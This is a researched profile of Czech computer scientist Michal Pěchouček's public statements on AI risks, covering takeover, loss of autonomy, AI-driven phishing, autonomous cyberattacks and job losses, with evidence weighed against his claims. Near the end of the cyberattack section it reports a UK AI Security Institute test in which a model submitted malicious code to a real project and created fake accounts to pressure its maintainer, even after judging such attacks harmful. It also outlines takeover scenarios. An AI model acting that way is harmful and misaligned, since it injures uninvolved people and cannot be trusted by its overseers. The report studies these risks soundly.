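# Michal Pěchouček's public views on the future and risks of AI

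## Who Pěchouček is and where he has spoken about AI

Michal Pěchouček is a Czech computer scientist and, since February 2026, rector of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU). He has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1990s as a university researcher and company founder. From 2019 to 2024 he was also chief technology officer (CTO) of Avast and then of Gen, which make consumer security software. Czech newspapers and broadcasters regularly ask him how AI will affect jobs, security and society, and he has answered in about forty interviews, talks and podcasts, mostly in Czech.

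### From software agents to the rectorate

Pěchouček joined the CTU staff in 1998, after studying technical cybernetics there and knowledge systems at the University of Edinburgh. He worked on multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that have to cooperate, bargain or compete. Each program, called an agent, works towards a goal and chooses its own steps. In air traffic, for example, each aircraft can have a program that plans its route and settles conflicts with nearby aircraft, so that no central controller has to plan every route. AgentFly Technologies, which Pěchouček co-founded in 2008, specialised in controlling autonomous aircraft traffic. His CV, *Michal Pěchouček* (2025), which CTU published before the rector's election, lists a 2006 award for the best applied paper at the field's international conference and the Czech Head, a national science prize he received in 2010 for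 his multi-agent research. He became a professor the same year.

Pěchouček founded the Artificial Intelligence Center (AIC) at CTU's Faculty of Electrical Engineering with several colleagues and doctoral students. The faculty (CTU, *About group*) and the centre's site (AIC) date the founding to 2001. In his CV, Pěchouček gives 2000 and calls himself the founder, while his staff profile (AIC, *Michal Pěchouček*) lists him as "co-founder". By August 2016 the centre's research had spread well beyond multi-agent systems. In a press release that month, CTU (2016) named US government agencies, Czech and European research funds, and companies such as Cisco, Google and Foxconn among the centre's backers. The centre now also works on game theory, robotics, machine learning and cybersecurity.

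Two of his companies grew out of this research environment. Cognitive Security, which he co-founded in 2009, was an early developer of machine learning for cybersecurity. Cisco bought it in 2013, and Pěchouček then set up Cisco's research centre in Prague and ran it until 2016. From 2015, Blindspot Solutions developed AI for industry. The Adastra Group bought it in 2018 according to his CV, or in 2017 according to the biography on CXOTalk's *Michal Pechoucek, Gen*, the guest page of an American interview series.

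He became Avast's CTO in late 2019 and took four AI scientists from CTU with him. In 2022 Avast merged with the American company NortonLifeLock to form Gen, where he remained CTO until 2024, responsible for products used by about half a billion people. His October 2025 CV lists a partnership in Evolution Equity Partners, a venture capital firm that specialises in cybersecurity, and an investment in Resistant AI, which protects financial firms against attacks on their AI systems. Such businesses earn money from some of the dangers he describes, so he has a financial interest in the subject, though that does not make his descriptions wrong.

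Pěchouček first ran for rector in 2017 and lost. In May 2025 the CTU Academic Senate dismissed the rector, Vojtěch Petráček. On 22 October it elected Pěchouček in the first round with 28 votes, ahead of the vice-rector Radek Holý and the dean Petr Páta, as CTU (2025) reported. President Petr Pavel appointed Pěchouček on 20 January 2026, according to CTU (2026), and his four-year term began on 1 February.

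### Generative AI, language models, agents and takeover

Generative AI produces content such as text, images or computer code. It reached a mass audience in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Much of the AI in Pěchouček's earlier work did other things, such as detecting malware by sorting files into harmful and harmless ones. When he spoke about AI in 2019 or 2020, he probably had sorting and planning systems in mind more often than anything like a chatbot.

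A large language model is the technology behind ChatGPT and its competitors. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in enormous amounts of text. Training slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model after each error, and after very many adjustments the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further on sample answers and people's ratings so that it responds usefully to requests. Its behaviour is hard to explain or guarantee, partly because no programmer writes the rules by which it picks words.

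An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. Today the term usually refers to a language model with access to tools. A user sets a task, and the model chooses a step, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result, and repeats the process until the task is finished. The agents in Pěchouček's early research also pursued goals, but researchers typically wrote the agents' planning and negotiation methods by hand. In current agents, much of that ability comes from the language model.

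AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain power over humanity against its will. People who take it seriously usually reason that acquiring resources, copying itself or resisting a shutdown could help a very capable system achieve almost any goal that differs from its makers'. Humanity could lose control abruptly or through many small transfers of authority. The business magazine *Hrot* raised the science-fiction version of the scenario in an interview with Pěchouček, which CTU (2026) published in English.

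### His appearances and the state of the record

The oldest interviews come from his years as head of CTU's computer science department, 2016 to 2019. The department's website lists its researchers' media appearances. The AIC entries for those years include the newspaper *Lidové noviny*, the news site Deník.cz and two Czech Television programmes, the science interview *Hyde Park Civilizace* and the debate *Fokus Václava Moravce*. Each entry is only a line or two long, and few are dated. The topics include the dangers of AI, the jobs that will disappear and who makes the decisions about AI. He was therefore speaking in public about work and risk before he joined a security company, though the list doesn't show what he argued.

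A 2019 interview with the business daily *Hospodářské noviny* presents a similar difficulty, because the summary on the Czech AI site alphai.cz, *Artificial Intelligence Manipulates Us*, contains only the headline, some background and three of the questions, without his answers. The site files the summary in its 2019 archive. The newspaper attributed the headline to Pěchouček, but editors shorten and sharpen headlines, so this one is weak evidence for anything more specific than his topic.

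From late 2019 Pěchouček spoke more often in English, and as an Avast executive. He gave the opening keynote at CyberSec & AI Prague in October 2019. The account of it comes from a post on Avast's blog, *Top 10 Moments From the CyberSec & AI Prague Conference*, which gives the keynote one paragraph. Avast co-sponsored the event with CTU, so the post is marketing. He also appeared with Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, at DLD, a technology conference in Munich. The video is undated, but DLD introduces Pěchouček as Avast's CTO and Kasparov as the company's security ambassador, so they spoke between late 2019 and 2022, and both represented Avast.

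Rob Scammell's 2020 interview with Pěchouček for the British business site *Verdict* is one of the few English texts from the Avast years that consist of his own answers. Its biographical details need some care, because Pěchouček mentions having led departments at the University of Southern California, Berkeley and Edinburgh, whereas his CV lists stays of two or three months at each. Another 2020 interview, for the AI Science Café series, is an audio recording. His keynote at the BBC's AI 22 conference, *AI: Friend or Foe?*, with the broadcaster Babita Sharma, is a video, and its description comes from a copy of the BBC's page on another site.

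Czech journalists continued to interview Pěchouček in the same years. AIC lists interviews with the weekly *Respekt* on freedom of decision-making, the daily *Deník N* on security and freedom, and the magazine *Ekonom* on the future of middle management. In CTU's *Departement in media*, the department also announced an interview with the science magazine *Vesmír* on AI and jobs, but gave no date.

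The record is thinnest for the months after ChatGPT's release, which makes it hard to tell how he first reacted to it. SXSW's *Michal Pechoucek*, a speaker page from the 2023 festival in Texas, gives neither a title nor a subject for his session. The 45-minute CXOTalk video is undated, and his title as Gen's CTO only narrows the date to between 2022 and 2024.

AIC lists a second appearance on *Fokus Václava Moravce* and one on the Czech Television programme *Mozek v plechovce* ("Brain in a Can"). Both very probably aired between December 2023 and February 2024, because the list places them between news of the political deal on the EU's AI Act and news of OpenAI's video generator Sora. Later in 2024 he discussed elections, and then the Nobel Prize in Physics, on the news channel ČT24. The University of West Bohemia's AIweb posted notices of two podcasts that year, CzechCrunch's on 16 May and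 Čestmír Strakatý's on 6 August, though the recordings may be slightly older. In *newsletter #45*, the Prague AI association prg.ai, which he co-founded, announced a public conversation between him and Jan Romportl at its October festival, Days of AI.

The first long Czech text from his time as rector-elect is an interview in the university's magazine, Pražská technika (2025). Vladimíra Kučerová asked him about his career, his plans and the use of AI in research and teaching. She also raised the university's recent scandals and its fall in the rankings, although the magazine is an in-house publication.

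After he took office, CTU began posting English versions of his interviews, including four in May 2026. The translations are convenient but imprecise. CTU's reports of his election and appointment end with a note that they were translated with DeepL, and the introduction to an interview with *Vogue Leaders* that CTU (2026) posted calls the university "Czech University of Technical Education". The dates are when CTU posted the texts, not when the interviews took place. The *Vogue* interview appeared in English on 21 May, but the interviewer tells him that he has been rector for two months, which puts their conversation at about the beginning of April.

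Some of these posts are summaries, such as CTU's (2026) short text about his interview on the Christian television station TV Noe and Jonášová's (2026) about a Czech video she recorded with him for *Flow*, a programme of the business daily E15. CTU's (2026) version of the July interview for E15's magazine opens with the claim that he sees AI mainly as a new type of threat, which is the magazine's characterisation of him and not a quotation. AutoSAP's *How a cathedral is built according to Michal Pěchouček, Rector of CTU* (2026), an interview about universities and industry for the Czech car makers' association, carries a warning that its English is machine-translated. All these texts are reasonable evidence of his positions but poor evidence of his exact wording.

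The Czech originals from November 2026 are better sources. Mareš (2026) profiled him for *Hospodářské noviny* in *Zakladatelé místo zaměstnanců* ("Founders instead of employees"). Czech Radio had him on twice in a week, first on Radiožurnál with the journalist and YouTube creator Jiří Burýšek (Czech Radio, *Jiří Burýšek a Michal Pěchouček*, 2026), then on the science programme *Leonardo Plus* (Czech Radio, *Matematika je pod brutálním útokem AI*, "Mathematics is under brutal attack from AI", 2026). Both radio articles quote him in Czech, but only a few sentences from longer broadcasts. He now speaks for a university that wants students, research money and industrial partners, an interest that deserves as much attention as his earlier one in selling security software.

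| Date | His role | Venue | Subject | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–19 | Head of department, CTU | *Hyde Park Civilizace*, Czech Television | Dangers of AI, future of work | Notice, AIC |
| 2019 | Professor, CTU | *Hospodářské noviny* | Manipulation, opaque neural networks | Summary, alphai.cz |
| October 2019 | CTO, Avast | CyberSec & AI Prague, keynote | AI as a protector | Company blog, Avast |
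| Between late 2019 and 2022 | CTO, Avast | DLD, with Garry Kasparov | AI and security | Video, DLD |
| 2020 | CTO, Avast | *Verdict* | Career, AI in cybersecurity | English text, Scammell |
| 2020 | CTO, Avast | AI Science Café | AI and cybersecurity | Audio, AI Science Café |
| 2022 | CTO, Avast | BBC AI 22 conference, keynote | Power and threats of AI | Video, *AI: Friend or Foe?* |
| Between 2022 and 2024 | CTO, Gen | CXOTalk | No subject listed | Video, CXOTalk |
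| 2023 | CTO, Gen | SXSW | No subject listed | Speaker page, SXSW |
| Winter 2023–24 | Director, AIC | *Fokus Václava Moravce*, Czech Television | AI in medicine, education and science | Notice, AIC |
| May 2024 | Director, AIC | CzechCrunch podcast | Pace of AI, education | Notice, AIweb |
| August 2024 | Director, AIC | Čestmír Strakatý podcast | Breakthroughs and expectations | Notice, AIweb |
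| 2024 | Director, AIC | ČT24 | Elections, disinformation, deepfakes | Notice, AIC |
| November 2025 | Rector-elect, CTU | *Pražská technika* | AI in research and teaching | Czech text, Pražská technika |
| 6 May 2026 | Rector, CTU | *Hrot* | Takeover, human decision-making | English version, CTU |
| 11 May 2026 | Rector, CTU | TV Noe | Ethics and safety of AI | English summary, CTU |
| 19 May 2026 | Rector, CTU | E15, *Flow* | Cyberattacks, science, taxing AI | Czech video, English summary, Jonášová |
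| 3 July 2026 | Rector, CTU | E15 magazine | Jobs, fraud, influence on thinking | English version, CTU |
| 9 November 2026 | Rector, CTU | *Hospodářské noviny* | Start-ups, Europe | Czech text, Mareš |
| 17 November 2026 | Rector, CTU | Radiožurnál | Trust in chatbots | Czech text and audio, Czech Radio |
| 22 November 2026 | Rector, CTU | *Leonardo Plus* | Universities, science, programming | Czech text and audio, Czech Radio |

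## Takeover, manipulation and cyberattack: which dangers he takes seriously

When Pěchouček talks about the dangers of AI, he mostly means dangers to people's judgement. He worries about online services that steer what people see and choose, and about criminals who use language models to deceive people. He is much less interested in the danger of machines seizing power. In 2026 he also warned of AI systems that carry out cyberattacks themselves.

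### AI takeover and extinction

In October 2019, a month after joining Avast, Pěchouček was asked in an interview on the company's blog how AI threatened cybersecurity and the world. "Well, not in the way we see in the movies," he answered. He said that robotics was the dramatic part of AI, but that the danger lay in algorithms that predict what people want. He expressed a similar view in an interview with *Hrot* in May 2026. Goldbergerová (2026) writes in her summary of the interview that the science-fiction scenario of AI takeover doesn't frighten him. In his own words, the biggest danger is "of a completely different nature", which ranks takeover below another danger but doesn't rule it out.

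He explained himself at more length in the July interview with E15's magazine, which CTU (2026) published in English. People used to ask him whether AI could "eat us alive". He recalls answering, around 2010, that it couldn't, because people can do that themselves, and that bigger problems would come before AI had developed. He was thinking of new viruses, major wars and dangerous dictators, and he now says that all of them have come. Step by step, the argument is roughly this:

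1. People can destroy themselves without AI.
2. Viruses, wars and dictators will cause bigger problems before AI has matured.
3. Those problems will affect how AI develops.
4. So AI will not be what destroys us.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people's ability to ruin themselves doesn't prevent AI from ruining them too, just as nuclear weapons don't make pandemics harmless. The claim about viruses, wars and dictators concerns which disaster comes first, not how large each would be. Earlier disasters would remove the danger from AI only if they stopped its development, and so far they haven't. Covid-19 spread around the world in 2020, Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months later.

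The remark deserves only modest credit as a forecast, because Pěchouček is recalling it sixteen years later and E15 cites no text from the time. His categories are also very broad, and swine flu, a pandemic caused by a new virus, was still spreading in the first half of 2010.

But he also told E15 that in a world without shocks such as wars and epidemics, progress in AI would be unstoppable. E15 reports that he can hardly name a fundamental weakness that would reverse the trend or slow it much. If only wars and epidemics can slow AI, then by his argument humanity is protected from it only while the world is in a bad enough state to hold it back.

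On a kinder reading, he meant that people are responsible for the harm and AI is one of their tools. Kasparov took that position when he and Pěchouček spoke to *Forbes* in March 2023. In *Google AI and Microsoft ChatGPT Are Not Our Biggest Security Risks* (Paris, 2023), Kasparov says that people "still have the monopoly on evil" and that he never understood the fear of AI. Pěchouček's own comments in the article are about fraud and fake media, so they don't show that he agrees with all of this. In 2020, when Scammell asked him for humanity's biggest technological challenge, Pěchouček named immunology, putting disease ahead of computer threats. But the question came in the middle of a pandemic, and he mentioned AI as a means of predicting the next one.

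People who take extinction seriously usually begin with what future systems might be able to do. In *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that machines could surpass people and that developers don't know how to give them goals that reliably match human interests. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the American AI company Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). He considers current models low-risk.

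Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody has the data to calculate a better one. Still, it illustrates why we can conclude so little from the order of disasters. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, while the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of Covid-19. To answer Hubinger, Pěchouček would have to explain why the probability is far lower, but he gives no probability in the E15 or *Vogue* interviews, and CTU's summaries of his conversations with *Hrot*, TV Noe and *Flow* don't contain one either.

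He agrees with Bengio more than the remark about the movies suggests. He told *Vogue*, in the version that CTU posted, that he was a "big supporter" of AI safety and regulation, although he thinks universities run a greater risk by not using AI. According to CTU, he regretted on TV Noe that research on ethics and safety was having too little impact given how fast AI is developing. Bengio also argues that AI is progressing rapidly and that safety research is lagging. The open disagreement is over whether a very capable system would act against people's interests. On this, Pěchouček told E15 only that AI's weakness is its incomplete understanding of "negative phenomena in society". The English translation leaves it unclear whether he means that AI systems lack such understanding or that the field depends on peace and order more than it realises.

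### From echo chambers to the loss of autonomy

Pěchouček told *Hrot* that the biggest danger is the loss of autonomy, the gradual weakening of people's ability to make their own decisions. He described an early form of it to Avast in 2019. A service records what a person likes and clicks on, predicts what else will please them, and shows them more of the same. Each click seems to confirm the prediction. The person meets fewer opposing ideas, thinks less critically and becomes easier to manipulate. He called this a "tyranny of convenience" and compared people who see only what they already know to a species that has stopped evolving. His political example was an electorate split in half, where anyone who can sway a few small groups can decide the result.

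He did not think the technology had to work this way. He said developers could train AI to show people opposing views that have merit, and it was up to people not to fall into the trap of convenience. His *Hospodářské noviny* interview from about the same time had a blunter headline, "AI manipulates us", according to alphai.cz.

The evidence on echo chambers supports him only in part. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan, Jaime Settle, Emily Thorson and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with about 23,000 American users around the 2020 presidential election. For three months they cut the content these users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Such content was common, as Pěchouček would expect, but seeing less of it had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, and the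 researchers did not test his broader claim that people lose the capacity to decide.

Avast's blog returned to the subject in 2021, when Pěchouček appeared on the *Modern CTO* podcast. Lamb-Hall (2021), in *Meet the “Modern CTO” Michal Pechoucek*, reported that he wanted to use AI to protect people against manipulation and "big giants". She traced his protectiveness towards people with limited freedoms to his youth in the Eastern Bloc. She also said a later instalment would cover a "cognitive antivirus", a term that applies the idea of antivirus software, Avast's main product, to the mind.

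In *AI and Cybersecurity* (10 March 2023), a CXOTalk conversation with the host Michael Krigsman, Pěchouček said that the more a company knows about him, the better it can personalise what he sees, but the more it restricts his choices. He wanted to know why YouTube offered him particular videos and which of his past actions had led to them. In his view, the companies had powerful technology and users had very little of their own.

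Recommendation systems of this kind choose among existing articles and videos, whereas a chatbot can answer the question itself, so a person can hand over the whole decision. Pěchouček's 2026 phrase about people losing the ability to decide for themselves fits this kind of dependence better than a narrow news feed, although Goldbergerová's summary doesn't explain how he thinks the loss happens. Two of his other remarks from that year also concern dependence on AI. He told E15 that fewer people would use AI as a substitute for therapy if there were more psychologists. In November he told Czech Radio that one AI would partly check assignments that another AI had written, and called this slightly dystopian.

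People can delegate decisions without losing autonomy, though, as they do when they rely on doctors, lawyers and navigation apps. The danger begins when they can no longer judge the advice, or when whoever gives it is pursuing a different aim. Pěchouček doesn't say in these interviews when delegation becomes a loss of autonomy or how to measure that loss, so his claim that it is the biggest danger is hard to test.

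*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, 2025) warns that a slow loss of human influence could itself lead to catastrophe, even if no AI system rebels. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed them as workers, consumers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want, and any that decline to hand work over risk falling behind their competitors. The losses also reinforce one another, for example when firms that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence the law. People could permanently lose control of the institutions they depend on.

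Pěchouček focuses on the individual mind, while Kulveit and colleagues focus on institutions. A person could think as clearly as ever and still lose influence because no employer or government needed her. But the danger he describes could worsen the one they describe, since people who have stopped deciding for themselves are less likely to notice or resist their loss of influence. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, his contrast between takeover and a danger "of a completely different nature" is too sharp, because the slow process could leave humanity just as powerless. He doesn't draw that conclusion, and he doesn't mention the paper in either the E15 or the *Vogue* interview.

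Their argument is also open to dispute. AI advisers that faithfully served their users could help people notice and resist threats to their interests. Pěchouček expressed a similar hope in 2019, when he said that AI could broaden people's views.

### Cognitive attacks

A cognitive attack is Pěchouček's term for an attack that targets a person's judgement instead of a device. A typical example is phishing, in which a message tricks the reader into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. He told CXOTalk that a successful attack needs three things:

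- data about the victim, such as what they read, like and do online, so that the attacker can personalise the message
- a stolen identity, because people are more likely to click on something that comes from a friend
- AI that can write a believable text

Crude scams catch some people without any of the things on Pěchouček's list, and he said of identity theft only that it makes an attack more effective. The list is better read as an explanation of why attacks were about to improve than as a set of requirements. Criminals already had personal data and stolen accounts. With large language models, they could also produce convincing text at almost no cost, so he expected an "explosion" of cognitive attacks.

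He was even more worried about attacks that learn. Scammers already used A/B testing, comparing different versions of an email to find out which worked best. Pěchouček described how they could automate the whole cycle. A language model writes a message, a tracker in the email or browser reports whether the victim responded, and the program adjusts the next message accordingly. He likened this to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Each victim could then receive a unique message, which would make filtering harder.

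He cited Gen's data from almost half a billion devices to show how far attackers had already moved from targeting machines to targeting people. He said that 30% of the attacks Gen saw were classical malware aimed at devices and networks, and 70% were phishing, scams and other attacks on human cognition. These figures cover attacks on the customers of a consumer security company, and he didn't explain how Gen counted them. They don't measure how much money people lost or how many of the messages came from AI, and phishing was common long before ChatGPT. Gen also stood to gain from the conclusion that ordinary people needed a new kind of protection.

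Later in the conversation he predicted that short attacks, which need a single click, would give way to persistent ones. An attacker might spend months changing what someone believes, or move them from one echo chamber to another, until they are easier to exploit. This 2023 prediction connects his work on fraud with his 2019 worry about echo chambers, although in 2019 he saw the isolation mostly as a by-product of convenience rather than something an attacker causes deliberately. Pěchouček agreed with Krigsman's suggestion that misinformation was therefore a cybersecurity problem as well as a social media problem.

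The comparison is partly useful, because scammers and propagandists can use the same personal data and language models, and defenders can look for similar patterns. But in a scam, an offender takes a victim's money, whereas a person who believes a false political story may not think he has lost anything, and the person who shared it may believe it too. The company behind a recommendation system usually wants attention or sales and has no wish to harm the user. Pěchouček calls all of these "manipulation". His reasoning is most convincing for fraud, where the attacker's aim is clear, and weakest for misinformation, where somebody first has to decide what is false.

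He seemed aware of that last difficulty. He told CXOTalk that a "manipulation firewall" in the browser to hide fake news could not work, and would reduce people's mental fitness if it did. He wanted to keep the right to decide which news to believe. Ten days later, in the article by Paris, he repeated that nobody could build a firewall against cognitive threats, and added that faked videos might lead people to question whether anything is real. Nobody mentioned extinction in the CXOTalk conversation.

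### Autonomous cyberattacks

In July 2026 Pěchouček told E15 that he had long been warning that AI would one day commit a cyberattack. "And now it is happening," he said. His earlier interviews partly support this. The automated phishing cycle he described in 2023 is a cyberattack that AI runs largely by itself, but it targets people. He was much less worried about attacks on computers. He told CXOTalk that his researchers at Gen had shown that ChatGPT could generate malware, but he thought the added value for criminals was "only limited", because they had used scripts to write malware automatically for fifteen years and writing the code was a small part of their work.

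That was a sensible judgement about the ChatGPT of early 2023, which could write code on request but left the rest of an attack to the user. An AI agent can do much of that work itself, from finding a weakness in a network to exploiting it. Pěchouček's warnings about cyberattacks grew stronger as agents arrived, so he could fairly say that the facts had changed, but it is harder to accept that he had been giving this particular warning all along.

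He went further in the *Flow* interview, which CTU summarised about six weeks before it published the one with E15's magazine. According to CTU's summary (2026), systems such as Anthropic's Mythos model can already find weaknesses in any network autonomously. CTU paraphrased him, so "any" may be stronger than what he said in Czech.

The evidence for the general claim is good. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, had identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to an opinion piece in a Belgian newspaper by the Brussels professor Vincent Ginis and the Public AI co-founder Sam Klein (Ginis and Klein, in *VUB professor Vincent Ginis in De Standaard*). That total shows how widely the model could find flaws, but not that it would find one in every network. Finding a flaw in a program is also only the first step in attacking an organisation that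 uses it. Ginis and Klein bring up the announcement to argue that the human brain is full of vulnerabilities too, which is very close to Pěchouček's idea of a cognitive attack.

Pěchouček also told *Flow* that attack is cheap while defence grows more and more expensive, and he named North Korea as a regime that could take advantage of this. Defenders have to fix every flaw on every machine, because an attacker needs only one. A regime like North Korea's may not need access to the best American models for long. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. But defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Anthropic used Mythos for this in Project Glasswing, which Ginis and Klein say has the support of dozens of American organisations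 and $100 million in funding. Whether attack stays cheaper will depend largely on how quickly people install the fixes.

A British government test supports his claim that AI can now commit an attack, and it also makes the risk of takeover harder to dismiss. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines what Claude Mythos 5 did during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer, so it attacked a person's judgement as well as software. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and it reported no resulting harm. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately,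 it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less. One incident under those conditions is very far from a takeover, but people who fear a takeover worry about systems that can identify an action as harmful and still take it.

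## Jobs and the case for taxing AI

Pěchouček talked about disappearing jobs before ChatGPT existed, though it isn't clear whether he thought new ones would replace them. The title of his undated *Vesmír* interview is a question about whether AI will give people work or take it from them, but CTU's notice doesn't include his answer. His clearest statements on the subject come from 2026.

### Big changes within five years

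In April 2026 a Czech Television reporter asked Pěchouček whether AI agents would have the greatest effect on the job market. In the English transcript posted by CTU (2026), he answered that agents were changing software development the most, but that software development was a very small part of the market. He still expected AI, in one form or another, to have a "completely transformative impact" on work. It would free people from work they may not want to do, but also change the demand for human workers. He saw the first sign of this change in unemployment among American graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

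He was gloomier on *Flow* in May. According to CTU's summary, he said AI would hit the middle class hardest, including programmers, lawyers and banking analysts. He also said the next five years would decide the stability of Western society. In July he told E15's magazine, in the version CTU posted, that he expected "big changes in five years". He called this a personal feeling, but said it "may be more of an understatement than an overstatement".

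The forecast will be hard to check in 2031, because he gives no number of jobs, unemployment rate or wage level. He also gave two different timetables for preparing. On *Flow* he wanted politicians to be ready for changes that are science fiction to them today, whereas he told E15 that in five years we would understand "which way the puck is going" and would then have to be able to prepare. If the next five years decide whether Western society stays stable, preparing at the end of them is too late. The *Flow* timetable also fits better with his *Hrot* interview. According to CTU's summary, he worried there about the loss of autonomy and a pace of change that society can't match.

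### The last mile of automation

Pěchouček doesn't expect AI to push people out of work completely, even in offices, because of the cost of what he calls the last mile of automation, the final part of a task. The phrase comes from delivery and telecommunications, where the last stretch to each customer is often the most expensive. Routine cases are cheap to automate because they resemble one another. Unusual cases are harder, and somebody has to answer for the mistakes. At some point it costs less to pay a supervisor than to build a system that needs none. He told E15 that removing human supervision entirely would be extremely expensive in the car industry and in software, and that in software doing so was almost unnecessary. People would therefore lose their jobs to "a person who can work with" AI rather than to AI itself.

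Pěchouček's two claims could both be true even if most jobs disappeared. Suppose a company employs 100 people to write software, and AI takes over everything except the last mile, which needs ten supervisors. People still have a role, and all ten can work with AI, but the other 90 jobs are gone. Skill with AI helps decide who stays, but training all 100 people equally well would not have saved those jobs, because the company would still have needed only ten supervisors.

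How many people the company needs depends on demand. For all 100 to stay, customers would have to want ten times as much software, which could happen if it became much cheaper. Economists call the response of demand to price its elasticity. If the price falls to a tenth and the elasticity is a constant *e*, demand grows by a factor of 10^*e*, and the company needs 100 × 10^(*e* − 1) people. With an elasticity of 1 it keeps all 100. With 0.5 it keeps about 32, and with 1.3 it needs about 200. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payrolls, makes the same general point that higher productivity can either reduce or increase employment. Pěchouček told E15 that he expects demand for psychologists to grow well beyond demand for software engineers, but he didn't say how much more software he thinks people will want.

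His reassurance is compatible with his warning about the middle class if he means that occupations will survive with far fewer people in them. Law firms could still employ some lawyers, for example, even if AI replaced many. But he also told E15 that anyone who masters basic subjects such as mathematics and physics need not fear technological change. Many programmers have that training, and he put programmers among those AI would hit hardest. His confidence in the last mile is also hard to reconcile with his view that only wars or epidemics could stop AI's progress, because work that is safe only because it is expensive to automate loses that protection when the price falls.

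Employers increasingly want people who can use AI. In *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, an opinion piece for *Newsweek*, Greathouse (2026) cites a National Association of Colleges and Employers survey in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share in autumn 2025. She also warns that companies that automate junior tasks may weaken their supply of future managers. The same problem affects the supervisors Pěchouček describes, who need experience that people have traditionally gained in junior jobs.

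### Unemployed graduates and missing office jobs

His April remark about STEM graduates was roughly right for computing but too broad. The latest American figures by subject when he spoke used 2024 data. Ngo (2026), in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*, reported unemployment of 7% among recent computer science graduates and 7.8% among those in computer engineering, compared with 5.6% for all recent graduates. Skinner put the rate in physics at 6.6%, which slightly weakens the advice to master physics. But anthropology had the highest rate, at 7.9%, so a technical degree can't be the whole explanation.

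These rates are also very uncertain, because the survey behind them includes few graduates of any one subject. *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*, from the American think tank EIG, calculated the margins of error for the previous year's data. The 7.5% rate for computer engineering could have been anything from 4% to 11%, and the rate for physics anything from 2% to 12%. EIG also found that 90% of young computing graduates had a job in 2023, a higher share than in the decade before the pandemic. That is hard to reconcile with Pěchouček's claim that nothing like this had happened for 20 years.

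Newer figures for graduates of all subjects are mixed. The usual source is the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, which covers people aged 22 to 27. According to a local news report, *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), their unemployment rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, then fell to 5.2% in the third quarter. The share in jobs that don't usually require a degree rose slightly that quarter, to 42.5%. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026, when new graduates enter the market. They found no significant rise in unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. An average over all subjects could still hide a weaker job market for computing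 graduates.

The best support for Pěchouček comes from a US Census Bureau working paper that separates graduates by subject. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured each subject's exposure to AI by the tasks in the jobs its graduates usually took. According to the Census Bureau's page for the paper, initial employment among graduates of the most exposed subjects fell by five percentage points and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

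Economists disagree about how much of the wider weakness is due to AI. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks that new research on graduates' subjects strengthens the case that AI is to blame, but that technology companies are also still correcting their earlier hiring. EPI's *Class of 2026* attributes the weakness to slow hiring in every industry, and notes that the information sector, which many consider especially exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

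Brynjolfsson and colleagues had much larger samples, with payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses across the economy. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to replace tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to help workers. This gives some support to Pěchouček's view that being able to work with AI is an advantage.

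These results are descriptive and don't prove that AI caused the decline. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when the researchers account for education. But it continued long after interest rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology companies, so neither interest rates nor the technology sector alone explains it.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a study of white-collar work (Burning Glass Institute, *All Research*). According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the study found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million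 jobs. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

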